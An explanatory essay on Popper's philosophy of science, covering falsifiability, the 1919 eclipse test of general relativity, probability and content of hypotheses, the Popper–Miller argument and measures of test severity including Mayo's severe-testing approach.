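# Must a scientific hypothesis "stick its neck out"? Bold conjecture, severe testing and belief in proportion to evidence

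## What does it mean for a hypothesis to take a risk?

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to a question about the world, put forward before anyone knows whether it is true. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a hypothesis belongs to science only if some possible observation could show it to be false. He urged scientists to prefer bold hypotheses, meaning those that claim a lot and so would be refuted by many possible observations. In his view, a hypothesis earns its standing only by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Many scientists admire these ideas, but philosophers have been more critical. Some point to theories that scientists rejected and later revived, which suggests that a failed test is less final than Popper's account seems to require. Others hold that people should believe a hypothesis only as far as the evidence supports it, and that a bold hypothesis that conflicts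 with currently accepted theories deserves little belief at first.

### Einstein, Freud, Adler and Marx

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced his view to 1919, when he was a student in Vienna. Four theories excited his circle: Albert Einstein's relativity, Karl Marx's theory of history, Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis, and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, with whom Popper did social work among working-class children. That summer he came to suspect that the last three had more in common with myth than with science. He did not mean that they were false and Einstein's true, since few of his friends, he recalled, would have said that they believed Einstein's theory of gravitation.

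It bothered Popper that theories like Adler's seemed to explain everything. He once described to Adler a case that did not strike him as particularly Adlerian. Adler immediately analysed it in terms of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that the earlier cases were no sounder than the new one, and that each had counted as support merely because Adler could describe it in his theory's terms.

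Popper's best-known illustration compares a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse towards an acceptable end. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper came to think that this universal fit, which admirers saw as the theories' great strength, was their weakness, because a theory that fits whatever people do gains no support from any particular thing they do.

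Popper objected to Marxism for a different reason. Marx had made testable predictions, and Popper thought that events had refuted them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, these were that capitalism would destroy itself and that common ownership would come first in the most developed economies. Popper thought Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. On this account, Marxism originally risked being refuted, unlike psychoanalysis, but its defenders later removed that risk.

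### The eclipse of 1919

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends starlight passing close to it, so a star near the Sun's edge should appear slightly further from the Sun than it otherwise would. This is a prediction, a statement that follows from a hypothesis and that we can check by observation. Because daylight normally hides such stars, astronomers had to photograph them during a total eclipse and compare the images with photographs of the same stars taken at night.

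Einstein's theory predicts a shift of 1.75 seconds of arc for a star exactly at the Sun's edge (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's theory predicts half that, about 0.87, if light consists of particles that gravity pulls like any other matter. If gravity does not act on light, there is no shift.

Two British expeditions photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919, Arthur Eddington's from Príncipe, an island off West Africa, and the other from Sobral in Brazil. Eddington, Frank Dyson and Charles Davidson published the results in 1920. The Príncipe plates showed that the Sun had bent starlight by 1.61 seconds of arc, with a probable error of 0.30, and the best Sobral plates gave 1.98, with a probable error of 0.12. Both figures were roughly right. The lecture notes *Popper, Falsification and Scientific Demarcation* describe the bending as "less than predicted in Principe, more than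 predicted in Brazil". Another telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure. The astronomers gave that result little weight because the star images were out of focus, which they blamed on the Sun heating the mirror.

Popper was impressed by the risk in Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. He wrote that if the effect had been definitely absent, the theory would simply have been refuted, and that everybody before Einstein would have expected it to be absent. He added in a footnote that this was a slight oversimplification, since classical theory could yield about half the effect. The footnote matters because if zero had been the only alternative, any clear outward shift would have supported Einstein. Instead, the astronomers had to distinguish 1.75 arcseconds from 0.87, and one of their three telescopes gave a result closer to 0.87. Popper allowed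 that the instruments of the time could not settle the matter with complete assurance, but for his purpose it was enough that the results could have gone against the theory.

As the out-of-focus plates show, nobody can deduce the position of a speck on a photographic plate from Einstein's theory alone. The astronomers also needed assumptions about the lenses, the mirrors and the plates. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions, and when a prediction fails, one of them may be wrong even though the hypothesis is right. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2003) gives a simpler example in *Theory and Reality*, an introduction to the philosophy of science. If a piece of iron seems to shrink when heated, perhaps the sample was not iron.

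Background knowledge is everything that people take for granted while they test a hypothesis, so it determines what they would expect if they had never heard of the hypothesis. For Popper, a prediction is risky if, "unenlightened by the theory in question", we should have expected something incompatible with the theory. The prediction that the Sun will rise tomorrow could fail, but it isn't risky in this sense, because everyone expects the sunrise anyway.

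### Falsifiable and falsified

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it, although no number of white swans could prove it. "Unicorns exist" is not falsifiable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because failing to find unicorns in one place leaves open that they live in another. Popper proposed falsifiability as the line between science and everything else, and he called drawing this line the problem of demarcation.

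Calling a hypothesis falsified, rather than just falsifiable, means that people have made an observation that contradicts it and have accepted that observation. Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion are good approximations, but later physics refuted them as exact statements. Newton's theory is also false. The philosopher Percival stresses in *Karl Popper on the Web* that Popper still counted both as science. Truth therefore cannot have been Popper's test of whether a theory is scientific.

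Popper thought unfalsifiable ideas could still be meaningful and valuable. He did not doubt that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was of considerable importance, and he thought nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths that people later made testable.

Hypotheses about chance fit Popper's criterion badly. If a coin is fair, a hundred heads in a row is extremely improbable but still possible. Godfrey-Smith observes that, strictly speaking, the claim that the coin is fair therefore forbids nothing and takes no risk, so the criterion would class a great deal of ordinary science as unscientific. Popper replied that scientists in each field may decide how improbable an outcome must be before they treat it as ruled out, which is roughly what they do. Godfrey-Smith thinks this concession badly damages Popper's original picture, in which an accepted observation refutes a theory by deductive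 logic, without any decision about probabilities.

### Two kinds of boldness

Popper returned to the subject in a long 1974 reply to his critics, part of which appears in German as *Das Abgrenzungsproblem* (1974). He wrote that a conjecture is bold if and only if it takes a great risk of being false, meaning that things could be otherwise and, at the time, seem to be otherwise. He distinguished two kinds of boldness. A scientist may guess at a reality hidden behind the appearances, and the guess is bolder the further it lies from them. A scientist may also predict something about the appearances themselves that people have overlooked and that must be there if the guess is right.

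The Greek astronomer Aristarchus and, much later, Copernicus made bold conjectures about hidden reality. They put the Sun at rest in the centre of the universe, against every accepted view and the evidence of the senses, but they only reinterpreted the known appearances. So far as that is true, Popper was willing to call their theories unscientific, or metaphysical, though he granted that this was a gross simplification in the case of Copernicus, who did make some minor predictions. Kepler went further by drawing exact predictions from his picture of the heavens. When he found that they disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations, he gave up one favourite idea after another. By Percival's account, he made seventy attempts to fit the data before he abandoned circular orbits for ellipses.

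Einstein's theory was bold both in its claims about hidden reality and in its predictions. It departed radically from Newton's, and Einstein drew three predictions from it, two of which nobody had thought of before. Popper proposed that boldness in prediction, together with a readiness to look for refutations, separates empirical science from myth and metaphysics. Boldness about hidden reality cannot separate them, since most creation stories also make bold claims about it.

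The phrase "stick its neck out" comes from Godfrey-Smith's summary of this view. To be scientific, he writes, a hypothesis "has to take a risk, has to 'stick its neck out.'" He gives no reference for the idiom, but Popper's 1974 reply contains a very similar image. In *Das Abgrenzungsproblem*, Aristarchus and Copernicus were not trying "ihren Kopf zu riskieren" (to risk their heads) by predicting new observable appearances, so the image is probably Popper's own. Godfrey-Smith applies it to the hypothesis rather than to the scientists.

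Logic determines whether an observation would contradict a hypothesis, whoever holds it, but people decide whether to look for that observation and whether to give up the hypothesis if they find it. Percival notes that a scientist may search earnestly for refutations of a theory that nothing could refute, and that the adherents of a refutable theory may never look for any. Godfrey-Smith is more concerned with whether people handle an idea scientifically, by connecting it with other ideas in a way that exposes it to observation. He thinks that Marxism and Freudianism each have scientific and unscientific versions. If he is right, Popper's criticism of psychoanalysis applies to how psychoanalysts handled their theory rather than to the theory itself.

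There is also some doubt about Popper's portrait of Einstein. In a marginal comment on *Science* (1957), Popper's 1953 lecture about these events, the philosopher of physics John Norton describes the opening as "creating the creation myth of a great discovery". In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton finds that Einstein had no special attachment to falsificationist ideas and used whatever method he felt would work best on the problem. This weakens the claim that great scientists work as Popper described, but the logical point about the eclipse would hold even if Einstein had cared nothing for the result.

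### Pursuing, testing and believing

According to Popper, Einstein did not believe that general relativity was true. He thought it a better approximation than Newton's theory, but at best an approximation to an undiscovered unified field theory. He said he would regard it as false even if all its predictions succeeded, yet he never doubted what the eclipse test would show. Popper inferred that a scientist can work on a theory without believing it. Percival objects that Einstein did believe his theory was closer to the truth than its rivals, and that this belief may well explain why he worked on it. The objection is fair, and it shows that we have to ask whether a person believes that a theory is exactly true, that it is better than its rivals, or that its next prediction will succeed.

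It still makes sense to distinguish between proposing, pursuing, testing and believing a hypothesis. To propose a hypothesis is to put it forward, and to pursue it is to spend time and money developing it. To test it is to compare its predictions with observations that might count against it. Belief comes in degrees, which many philosophers express as probabilities between 0 and 1.

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change such degrees of belief. Take a hypothesis H, a rival R and a piece of evidence E. In the form that uses odds, the rule is

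P(H given E) / P(R given E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given R)]

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor. The prior odds compare the two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the evidence is on H than on R.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an astronomer in early 1919 puts the odds on Einstein's theory against Newton's at 1 to 4. She judges a shift near 1.75 to be twenty times more probable on Einstein's theory, and a shift near 0.87 twenty times more probable on Newton's. If the plates show the larger shift, her odds rise to 5 to 1, a probability of about 0.83 if these are the only candidates. If they show the smaller shift, her odds fall to 1 to 80. Compare the man who drowns the child and the man who tries to save it. If Adler's theory makes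 each act just as probable as a rival theory does, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds do not change.

The arithmetic of probability gives a reason to want hypotheses to take risks, because a result can raise the odds on a hypothesis only if some other possible result would have lowered them. This was not Popper's reason, since he denied that passing a test justifies even slightly more confidence in a theory. Godfrey-Smith remarks that some scientists who admire Popper do not realise this. Popper instead spoke of corroboration, a theory's record of surviving severe tests, which he refused to treat as a probability.

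Whether a hypothesis must take a risk may depend on what one is doing with it. The demand is hard to reject in testing, because a procedure that could not have gone against the hypothesis has not tested it. As a condition for pursuing a hypothesis, it looks too strict, because astronomers who insisted on new predictions from the start would have rejected the Sun-centred system before Kepler could improve it. For belief, boldness may even count against a hypothesis until the evidence is in, because a hypothesis that claims more can be wrong in more ways. Before the expedition to Príncipe, the astronomer who put the odds at 1 to 4 had good reason both to join it and to think Einstein was probably wrong.

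## Why did Popper prefer improbable hypotheses?

Popper argued that scientists cannot be aiming for highly probable hypotheses, because they want hypotheses that say a lot about the world, and the more a hypothesis says, the less probable it is. He gave the argument in full in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), the English edition of a book first published in German in 1934. The notes and appendices he added to the English edition make the argument sharper.

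Popper opposed induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that experience cannot justify such inferences, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Many philosophers hoped that evidence could still make a law probable, even if it could not prove it. Others kept using induction anyway. As Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but defended induction on the ground that we have nothing better. Popper wanted to do without induction, so he had to show that scientists should not aim for probable hypotheses.

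### Saying more by ruling out more

Popper measured how informative a hypothesis is by what it rules out. He called the observation reports that would contradict a hypothesis its potential falsifiers, and the whole class of them its empirical content. Hypotheses can't be compared by counting their potential falsifiers, because there are always infinitely many. For example, "there is a black swan here" contradicts "all swans are white", and so does "there is a black swan here and it is raining". Popper therefore compared the classes by inclusion. Hypothesis A has more content than hypothesis B if every report that would refute B would also refute A, and some reports would refute A but not B.

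He illustrated this with the shapes of closed orbits. A circle is an ellipse with an eccentricity of zero, so "all planets move in circles" entails "all planets move in ellipses". The claim about circles is more precise, and a planet on a slightly flattened ellipse would refute it but not the claim about ellipses. Replacing "planets" with "heavenly bodies" makes either claim more universal, which also increases its content. But some pairs of claims cannot be ranked this way. A planet on a flattened ellipse would refute "all planets move in circles" but not "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses", while a comet on an egg-shaped path would refute the second claim but not the first.

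Popper then connected content with logical probability, the probability a statement has because of its logical form, before any evidence. A statement that leaves more possibilities open has a higher logical probability. "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" leaves every possibility open, so its probability is 1 and its content is zero. Popper suggested writing the content of a hypothesis H as 1 − P(H).

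Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, illustrate the contrast with a weather forecast for Turin, adapted from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts rain on three days of next month, and another predicts rain on the third, the fourth and the seventh. A month of thirty days has 2^30 (1,073,741,824) possible patterns of wet and dry days. Of these, 4,060 have exactly three wet days, and one has rain on only the three named days. If every pattern were equally probable, the vaguer theory would have about one chance in 264,000 of being right, and the more specific theory about one in a billion.

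These figures assume that all patterns of rain are equally likely, which is not true of real weather. Popper thought that any attempt to put all statements on a single scale of content would be partly arbitrary. But the specific forecast cannot be more probable than the general one, however the patterns are weighted, because rain on exactly the three named days entails rain on exactly three days.

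### Circles, ellipses and the rules of probability

The same holds after any amount of evidence. There are only two ways for "all planets move in ellipses" to be true: either all of them move in circles, or all move in ellipses and at least one of those ellipses is not a circle. Since these exclude each other, their probabilities add up. For any evidence E,

P(ellipses given E) = P(circles given E) + P(ellipses but not all circles, given E).

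The last term cannot be negative, so the claim about circles can never be more probable than the claim about ellipses. Suppose that years of observation fit circles perfectly and raise their probability to 0.9. The probability of ellipses is then at least 0.9 too, and it is exactly 0.9 only if non-circular ellipses have zero probability given the evidence. If the planets instead depart from circular orbits, as Tycho's data showed, the probability of circles falls sharply while that of ellipses may hardly change.

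Popper called this the crucial point of his criticism of inductive probability. He wrote that anyone who values high probability "must say very little", or better still nothing, since tautologies have the highest probability. He thought that palmists and soothsayers understand this and make their prophecies so vague that they can hardly fail. His more serious opponent was the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* (1921) proposed that evidence makes generalisations probable. Keynes agreed that a generalisation becomes less probable as it claims more. Popper asked why, in that case, a scientist who wanted probability would ever go beyond the observations.

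The problem also arises in ordinary statistics. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about a medical trial. The first is that the treated and untreated groups have exactly the same expected outcome. Statisticians often give this precise hypothesis probability zero because it picks out a single point among infinitely many. The second, that the expected outcomes differ by some unspecified amount, is then almost certain, but it predicts nothing definite enough to test severely.

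Popper's derivation is correct, but it covers only pairs of hypotheses in which one entails the other. Einstein's theory of gravitation does not entail Newton's, since the two make contradictory predictions about starlight. The rules of probability therefore don't determine which is more probable, and an astronomer can prefer the bolder theory on the evidence without violating them.

### Carnap's answer

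Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who did most to develop inductive probability, did not dispute Popper's account of content. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) also holds that one sentence includes all the information in another exactly when the first entails the second, and it also uses logical probability to measure the amount of information. Its example is a census of three people that records only sex and whether each person is young or old, which has 64 possible results. "The first person is a woman" leaves 32 of them open. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" contains more information because it leaves only 4 open.

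On this definition, a self-contradiction carries the most information because it rules out everything. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noted that no ideal receiver would accept it, and that information in their sense does not imply truth. Scientists therefore cannot want content alone. Popper excluded contradictions by requiring theories to be consistent, and he added that scientists choose content over probability if the theory has stood up well to its tests.

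Popper and Carnap disagreed about what "confirmation" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes one view: the degree to which E confirms H is the strength of the inductive argument from E to H. If that strength is P(H given E), Popper had a good objection, which Deborah Mayo quotes in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013). Suppose someone throws a fair die and reports an even number. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of some other number falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The report supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable.

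In the 1962 preface to his *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap replied by distinguishing two ideas that had both been called confirmation. One is the firmness of a hypothesis, which is how probable it is on the evidence, and the other is the increase in firmness, which is how much the evidence has raised that probability. According to Gemes, in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Carnap heavily emphasized the raising of a hypothesis's probability, which remains central to modern Bayesian theory. Popper's argument about circles and ellipses shows that firmness cannot be what scientists admire in a bold theory that has passed its tests. The argument does not rule out the increase in firmness, because evidence can make a bold hypothesis much more probable than it was and still leave it less probable than a vaguer one.

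How much a hypothesis gains from evidence, though, depends on how we measure the gain. Suppose we learn that it rained in Turin on exactly three days and that one of them was the third of the month. If all patterns of wet and dry days started out equally probable, the vague forecast of three wet days is now certain, and the specific forecast, which named the days, has a probability of 1 in 406. The evidence has multiplied the probability of the specific forecast by about 2.6 million and that of the vague one by about 264,000, so the specific forecast gained ten times as much by this measure. If we instead subtract the old probability from the new one, the vague forecast gained almost 1 and the specific one about 0.0025. Bayesians disagree about which measure to use, so Carnap's distinction answers Popper's objection without proving that bolder hypotheses always gain more.

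### Trading information against probability

Some philosophers have tried to work out how much improbability a gain in information is worth. Carl Hempel made an early proposal in *Inductive Inconsistencies* (1960). Accepting a true hypothesis gains the new information that it adds to what we know, and accepting a false one costs the same amount. The expected gain is therefore

new information × [2 × P(H given E) − 1],

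which is positive only if the hypothesis adds something and is more probable than not. A tautology adds no information, so accepting it gains nothing. If we measure new information by the improbability of the hypothesis on the evidence, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.75 scores 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. One with a probability of 0.95 scores only 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. The less probable hypothesis wins, although a hypothesis with a probability below one half would lose to saying nothing.

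Accepting every claim that is more probable than not leads to contradictions. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.99 for every ticket, but if all hundred claims were true, no ticket would win. Isaac Levi avoided this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) by having the inquirer first list the rival answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. The inquirer also chooses a number q between 0 and 1, which is higher the more she is willing to risk error for the sake of information. If there are n equally informative answers, she rejects those with a probability below q/n and concludes that the truth lies among the rest. With ten answers, someone who sets q at 1 rejects every answer with a probability below 0.1. A more cautious person who sets it at 0.2 rejects only those below 0.02, and so reaches a less informative conclusion. In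 the lottery, every ticket has the same chance of winning, so neither person rules any of them out.

Franz Huber's *Assessing Theories, Bayes Style* (2008) ranks theories by plausibility and informativeness. A more informative theory can rank above a more plausible one if it is only slightly less plausible. Huber argues that as evidence comes in, such a ranking will almost surely lead to the most informative of the true theories, provided that the evidence can distinguish between the theories.

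Hempel, Levi and Huber agree with Popper that scientists want more than high probability, and their proposals explain why nobody is content with tautologies. But none of them values improbability for its own sake. In their view, a hypothesis is worth considering because of how much we would learn if it were true, and its probability on the evidence still matters when deciding whether to accept it.

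### Do universal laws have probability zero?

Popper also had a stronger argument, that in an infinite universe every universal law has probability zero, however much evidence supports it. One such law is "all swans are white". If each swan has a probability of 1/2 of being white, independently of the others, the probability that ten swans are all white is 1/1,024. For n swans it is 1/2^n, which approaches zero as n grows. It also approaches zero if the probability for a single swan is any other number below 1. Popper gave another version that does not assume independence. If every proportion of white swans among n swans, from none to all, is equally probable, the probability that all are white is 1/(n + 1), which also approaches zero, but much more slowly.

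If Popper is right that a law has zero probability, evidence cannot raise it. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains that observing something a law implies normally makes the law more probable, but not if its probability is already 0 or 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, so a probability that starts at zero stays there.

The philosopher Bruce Langtry sets out the main version of the proof premise by premise, and he thinks Popper might have questioned the premise of independence. If that premise is true, seeing a million white swans gives no reason to expect the next one to be white. Popper accepted this. He argued that anyone who supposes one white swan makes another more probable is assuming a connection between them that pure logic cannot supply. He still held that people learn from experience, because a law's corroboration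 can increase while its probability stays at zero.

However, the rules of probability do not require independence. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.1 to the law that all swans are white and 0.9 to the hypothesis that each swan's colour is as random as a fair coin toss. Ten white swans are certain if the law is true and have a probability of 1/1,024 if it is not. After she sees them, her probability for the law is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024), or about 0.99. Her beliefs obey the rules even if there are infinitely many swans, so the law can start with a probability above zero.

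According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's obituary, *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, Howson showed that laws need not have a logical probability of zero in his 1973 paper *Must the Logical Probability of Laws Be Zero?* Carnap's own system, however, did give laws a probability of zero in an infinite universe. Carnap replied that scientists could in principle manage with predictions about particular cases, but Popper thought that this ignored the wish to explain the world. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, proposed a correction to Carnap's method that lets universal laws have positive probabilities both before and after the evidence is considered.

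Popper had another argument for zero probability, which does not require an infinite universe. Infinitely many incompatible laws can fit the same data, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. They can all be above zero if they shrink, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had proposed in 1921 that the simplest laws should get the highest probabilities. Popper objected that "all planets move in circles" is simpler than "all planets move in ellipses", since a circle has fewer adjustable quantities, but cannot be more probable, because the first law entails the second. The objection no longer applies if we compare circles with ellipses that are not circles. These exclude each other, so the rules of probability allow us to favour the circles. Popper thought the non-circular ellipses would still be more probable because there are more of them, but that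 once again assumes that every possibility deserves equal weight.

A probability of zero for every law would also be a problem for Popper's own theory. If content is 1 − P(H), then the laws about circles and ellipses both have a content of exactly 1, and the difference Popper relied on disappears. He noticed this and proposed comparing the two laws in very large but finite universes, where circles leave fewer possibilities open. Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, shows that Popper's formula for corroboration also cannot be applied if laws have probability zero on any evidence we might have, and that his definition of testability by content has a similar problem.

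### The Popper–Miller argument

In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller published *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, a two-page argument in *Nature* that does not rely on laws having probability zero. They remarked that Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years. The argument begins by splitting a hypothesis H into two claims, "H or E" and "H or not-E", which together are equivalent to H.

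The evidence E entails "H or E", so observing E makes that claim certain. Popper and Miller regarded this rise in probability as a matter of deduction. They took "H or not-E" to be the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, because it is exactly what one has to add to E to derive H. They argued that if evidence ever gave inductive support, it would have to raise the probability of "H or not-E".

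Yet its probability always falls or stays the same. "H or not-E" is false only when E is true and H is false, so before the observation its probability is

1 − P(E) × [1 − P(H given E)].

Once E is known, "not-E" is out of the question, so the whole claim has the same probability as H, namely P(H given E). Subtracting the old value from the new one gives a change of

−[1 − P(H given E)] × [1 − P(E)].

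Neither bracket can be negative, so the change can never be positive. It is zero only if E was already certain or if E makes H certain. With the die, let H be "six" and E be "even". "Six or even" is the same as "even", so its probability rises from 1/2 to 1. The probability of "six or odd" falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The net gain is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same as the gain for "six". Popper and Miller concluded that all support from evidence is deductive, and that the result was "completely devastating" to inductive probability.

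Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but critics deny that "H or not-E" is the part of H that goes beyond E. *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that most of the consequences of H usually follow from neither E nor "H or not-E" taken alone. For example, if H is "all swans are white" and E is "the first ten are white", H implies that the eleventh is white, but neither E nor "H or not-E" does. If one of the first ten were black, "H or not-E" would be true whatever the colour of the eleventh. So the prediction about the eleventh swan goes beyond the evidence but does not follow from the part of H that is supposed to contain everything beyond it. For the observer who gave the law a probability of 0.1, the ten white swans lower the probability of "H or not-E" from about 0.999 to 0.991. They also raise the probability that the eleventh is white from 0.55 to more than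 0.99, which is the kind of learning that people usually mean by induction.

Popper and Miller replied in 1987 that in such examples the evidence always has some deductive connection to the claim it supports. But almost any two claims are connected in their sense, since both entail that at least one of them is true. The reply therefore does not show that the increase in probability comes from deduction alone.

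Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, attacked the other half of the argument, that the gain of "H or E" is purely deductive. In one example the evidence raises a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6, and in another it lowers one from 0.7 to 0.6. "H or not-E" falls by 0.2 in both, so the difference must lie in "H or E", which rises by 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The logical relations are the same in both examples, so logic alone cannot account for the size of the gain. Giordano argues in *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) that the result has little to do with induction. If two parts' gains add up to the gain of the whole, and the part that E entails gains more than the whole, the other part has to lose. This is simple algebra and would hold for any measure of support. Martin and colleagues instead replace ordinary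 probability with a measure of how possible a hypothesis remains. On that measure, "H or not-E" can gain from the evidence under some conditions.

Even if the Popper–Miller argument fails, it does not follow that probability solves Hume's problem. Howson (2013) argues in *Hume's theorem* that the rules of probability support Hume. The observer of swans learned so quickly because she gave the law a starting probability of 0.1, which came from neither the rules nor her observations. In a passage that Martin and colleagues quote, Popper called it "shattering" that evidence with a Bayes factor of 1 can never change which hypothesis is more probable. For any hypothesis, one can invent a rival that fits everything seen so far, such as "all swans are white except those on a lake that nobody has visited". Until someone visits the lake, only the prior odds favour the simpler law.

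## What makes a test severe?

A trip to the unvisited lake would test the law that all swans are white against the rival that makes an exception for the lake, because the two make different predictions about the swans there. Counting another hundred white swans in a city park would not, because both predict white swans in the park. Popper wanted tests of the first kind, which he called severe, and proposed a way to measure their severity. Others have since proposed different measures, and a test that is severe by one measure can be weak by another.

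### Popper's ratio

Popper compared how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis. If H is the hypothesis, E the evidence and B the background knowledge, the severity of the test is

P(E given H and B) / P(E given B).

If the hypothesis H and background knowledge B together entail the evidence E, the numerator is 1. The severity then depends only on how improbable E was given B alone.

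Popper illustrated this with the discovery of Neptune in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1996). John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found it there. James Challis, who had Adams's figures, had already seen it near the predicted position, but it did not seem to move, so he disregarded it. Popper considered this reasonable, because an unknown star of that brightness could easily have been there anyway. If, to use invented numbers, the probability of finding such a star was 0.8 and that of finding a planet was 1 in 10,000, seeing a star would be a test of severity 1.25 and seeing a planet a test of severity 10,000. Popper suggested counting evidence as significant only if its probability on background knowledge was below one half, which rules out the soothsayers' vague prophecies.

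By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals P(H given E and B) / P(H given B), the number by which the evidence multiplies the probability of the hypothesis. Popper denied that passing tests makes a hypothesis probable, but anyone who gives the hypothesis a starting probability above zero can read his measure of severity this way. Since no probability can exceed 1, a hypothesis that starts at 0.5 can never pass a test of severity greater than 2, while one that starts at 0.001 can reach 1,000. So improbable hypotheses can pass more severe tests, as Popper wanted. The ratio differs from the Bayes factor. For the astronomer who gave Einstein odds of 1 to 4 before the 1919 eclipse, the Bayes factor was 20, but the probability rose only from 0.2 to 0.83, so the severity was about 4.2.

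The ratio does not depend on why anyone ran the test, so Popper added that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a sincere attempt to refute it. He compared a scientific test to an unfair examination, in which the examiner wants the candidate to fail. He doubted that logic could fully capture sincerity, but he thought scientists could get close to it by looking for crucial cases, where the hypothesis predicts one result and an accepted rival predicts another. Finding a white swan on a pond where we had good reason to expect a black one may support "all swans are white", whereas coming across yet another white swan usually does not.

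Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, emphasises that the sincerity of a test, in Popper's sense, does not depend on the scientist's state of mind. A scientist who badly wants a theory to be true can still test it sincerely, provided the predicted result was improbable and a serious rival theory predicted something else. Popper relied on other scientists, with different biases, to judge whether a test met these conditions.

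Popper also considered a stricter demand, that the evidence should be impossible if the hypothesis is false, and rejected it. Einstein's theory contradicts Newton's but also implies that Neptune is where Galle found it, so Galle's discovery could not rule out every alternative to Newton's theory. Popper still thought that it supported Newton's theory very strongly. On his account, a test only has to decide between the hypothesis and some other significant theory.

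### Mayo's two conditions

The philosopher Deborah Mayo agrees with Popper that only severe tests provide evidence, but she thinks he could not say why. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006), she attributes his followers' lack of progress to their failure to justify this principle. She develops the criticism in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. Calling a test severe means that it would probably have exposed a false hypothesis. Popper could not justify this claim about the test's reliability because he rejected induction.

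Mayo's definition has two conditions. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the test must have been very likely to produce worse agreement if the hypothesis were false. The probability in the second condition is a property of the test, namely how often it would give a less favourable result over many imagined repetitions if the hypothesis were false.

Her main example is an accident at a water plant. The cooling system is supposed to keep the mean temperature of the discharged water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and a mean above 153 would be an emergency for the ecosystem. Engineers take 100 readings at random times. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The engineers get an average of 152, which is two standard errors above 150 and enough for a conventional statistical test to reject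 the hypothesis that the mean is 150 or lower.

A conventional test stops there, but Mayo also asks how much higher than 150 the temperature is. Take the claim that the mean is above 151. If the claim is false, the mean is 151 or lower, and 151 is the hardest of these values to rule out. If the mean were exactly 151, 84% of averages of 100 readings would be below 152, so the claim has a severity of 0.84. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

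| Claim about the mean temperature | Severity if the readings average 152 | Severity if the readings average 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 149 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| Above 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

So an average of 152 is good evidence that the water is warmer than it should be but poor evidence of an emergency, because the engineers would get an average above 152 in 84% of cases if the mean were exactly 153. The method also guards against false reassurance. A conventional test would not reject 150 if the average were 151, but the claim that the mean is 150 or lower would have a severity of only 0.16, so the engineers could not conclude that the water was no warmer than it should be.

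A Bayesian who began by treating every temperature as equally probable would arrive at the same figures, but as degrees of belief. Mayo instead takes 0.84 to describe how well these readings have tested the claim, and she holds that a claim can be highly probable and still be badly tested.

Severity figures help readers avoid mistaking a tiny excess for a dangerous one when a sample is large enough to detect it. With 10,000 readings, the standard error falls to 0.1, so an average of 150.2 is again two standard errors above 150. The claim "above 150.1" then has a severity of 0.84, but the severity of "above 151" is practically zero.

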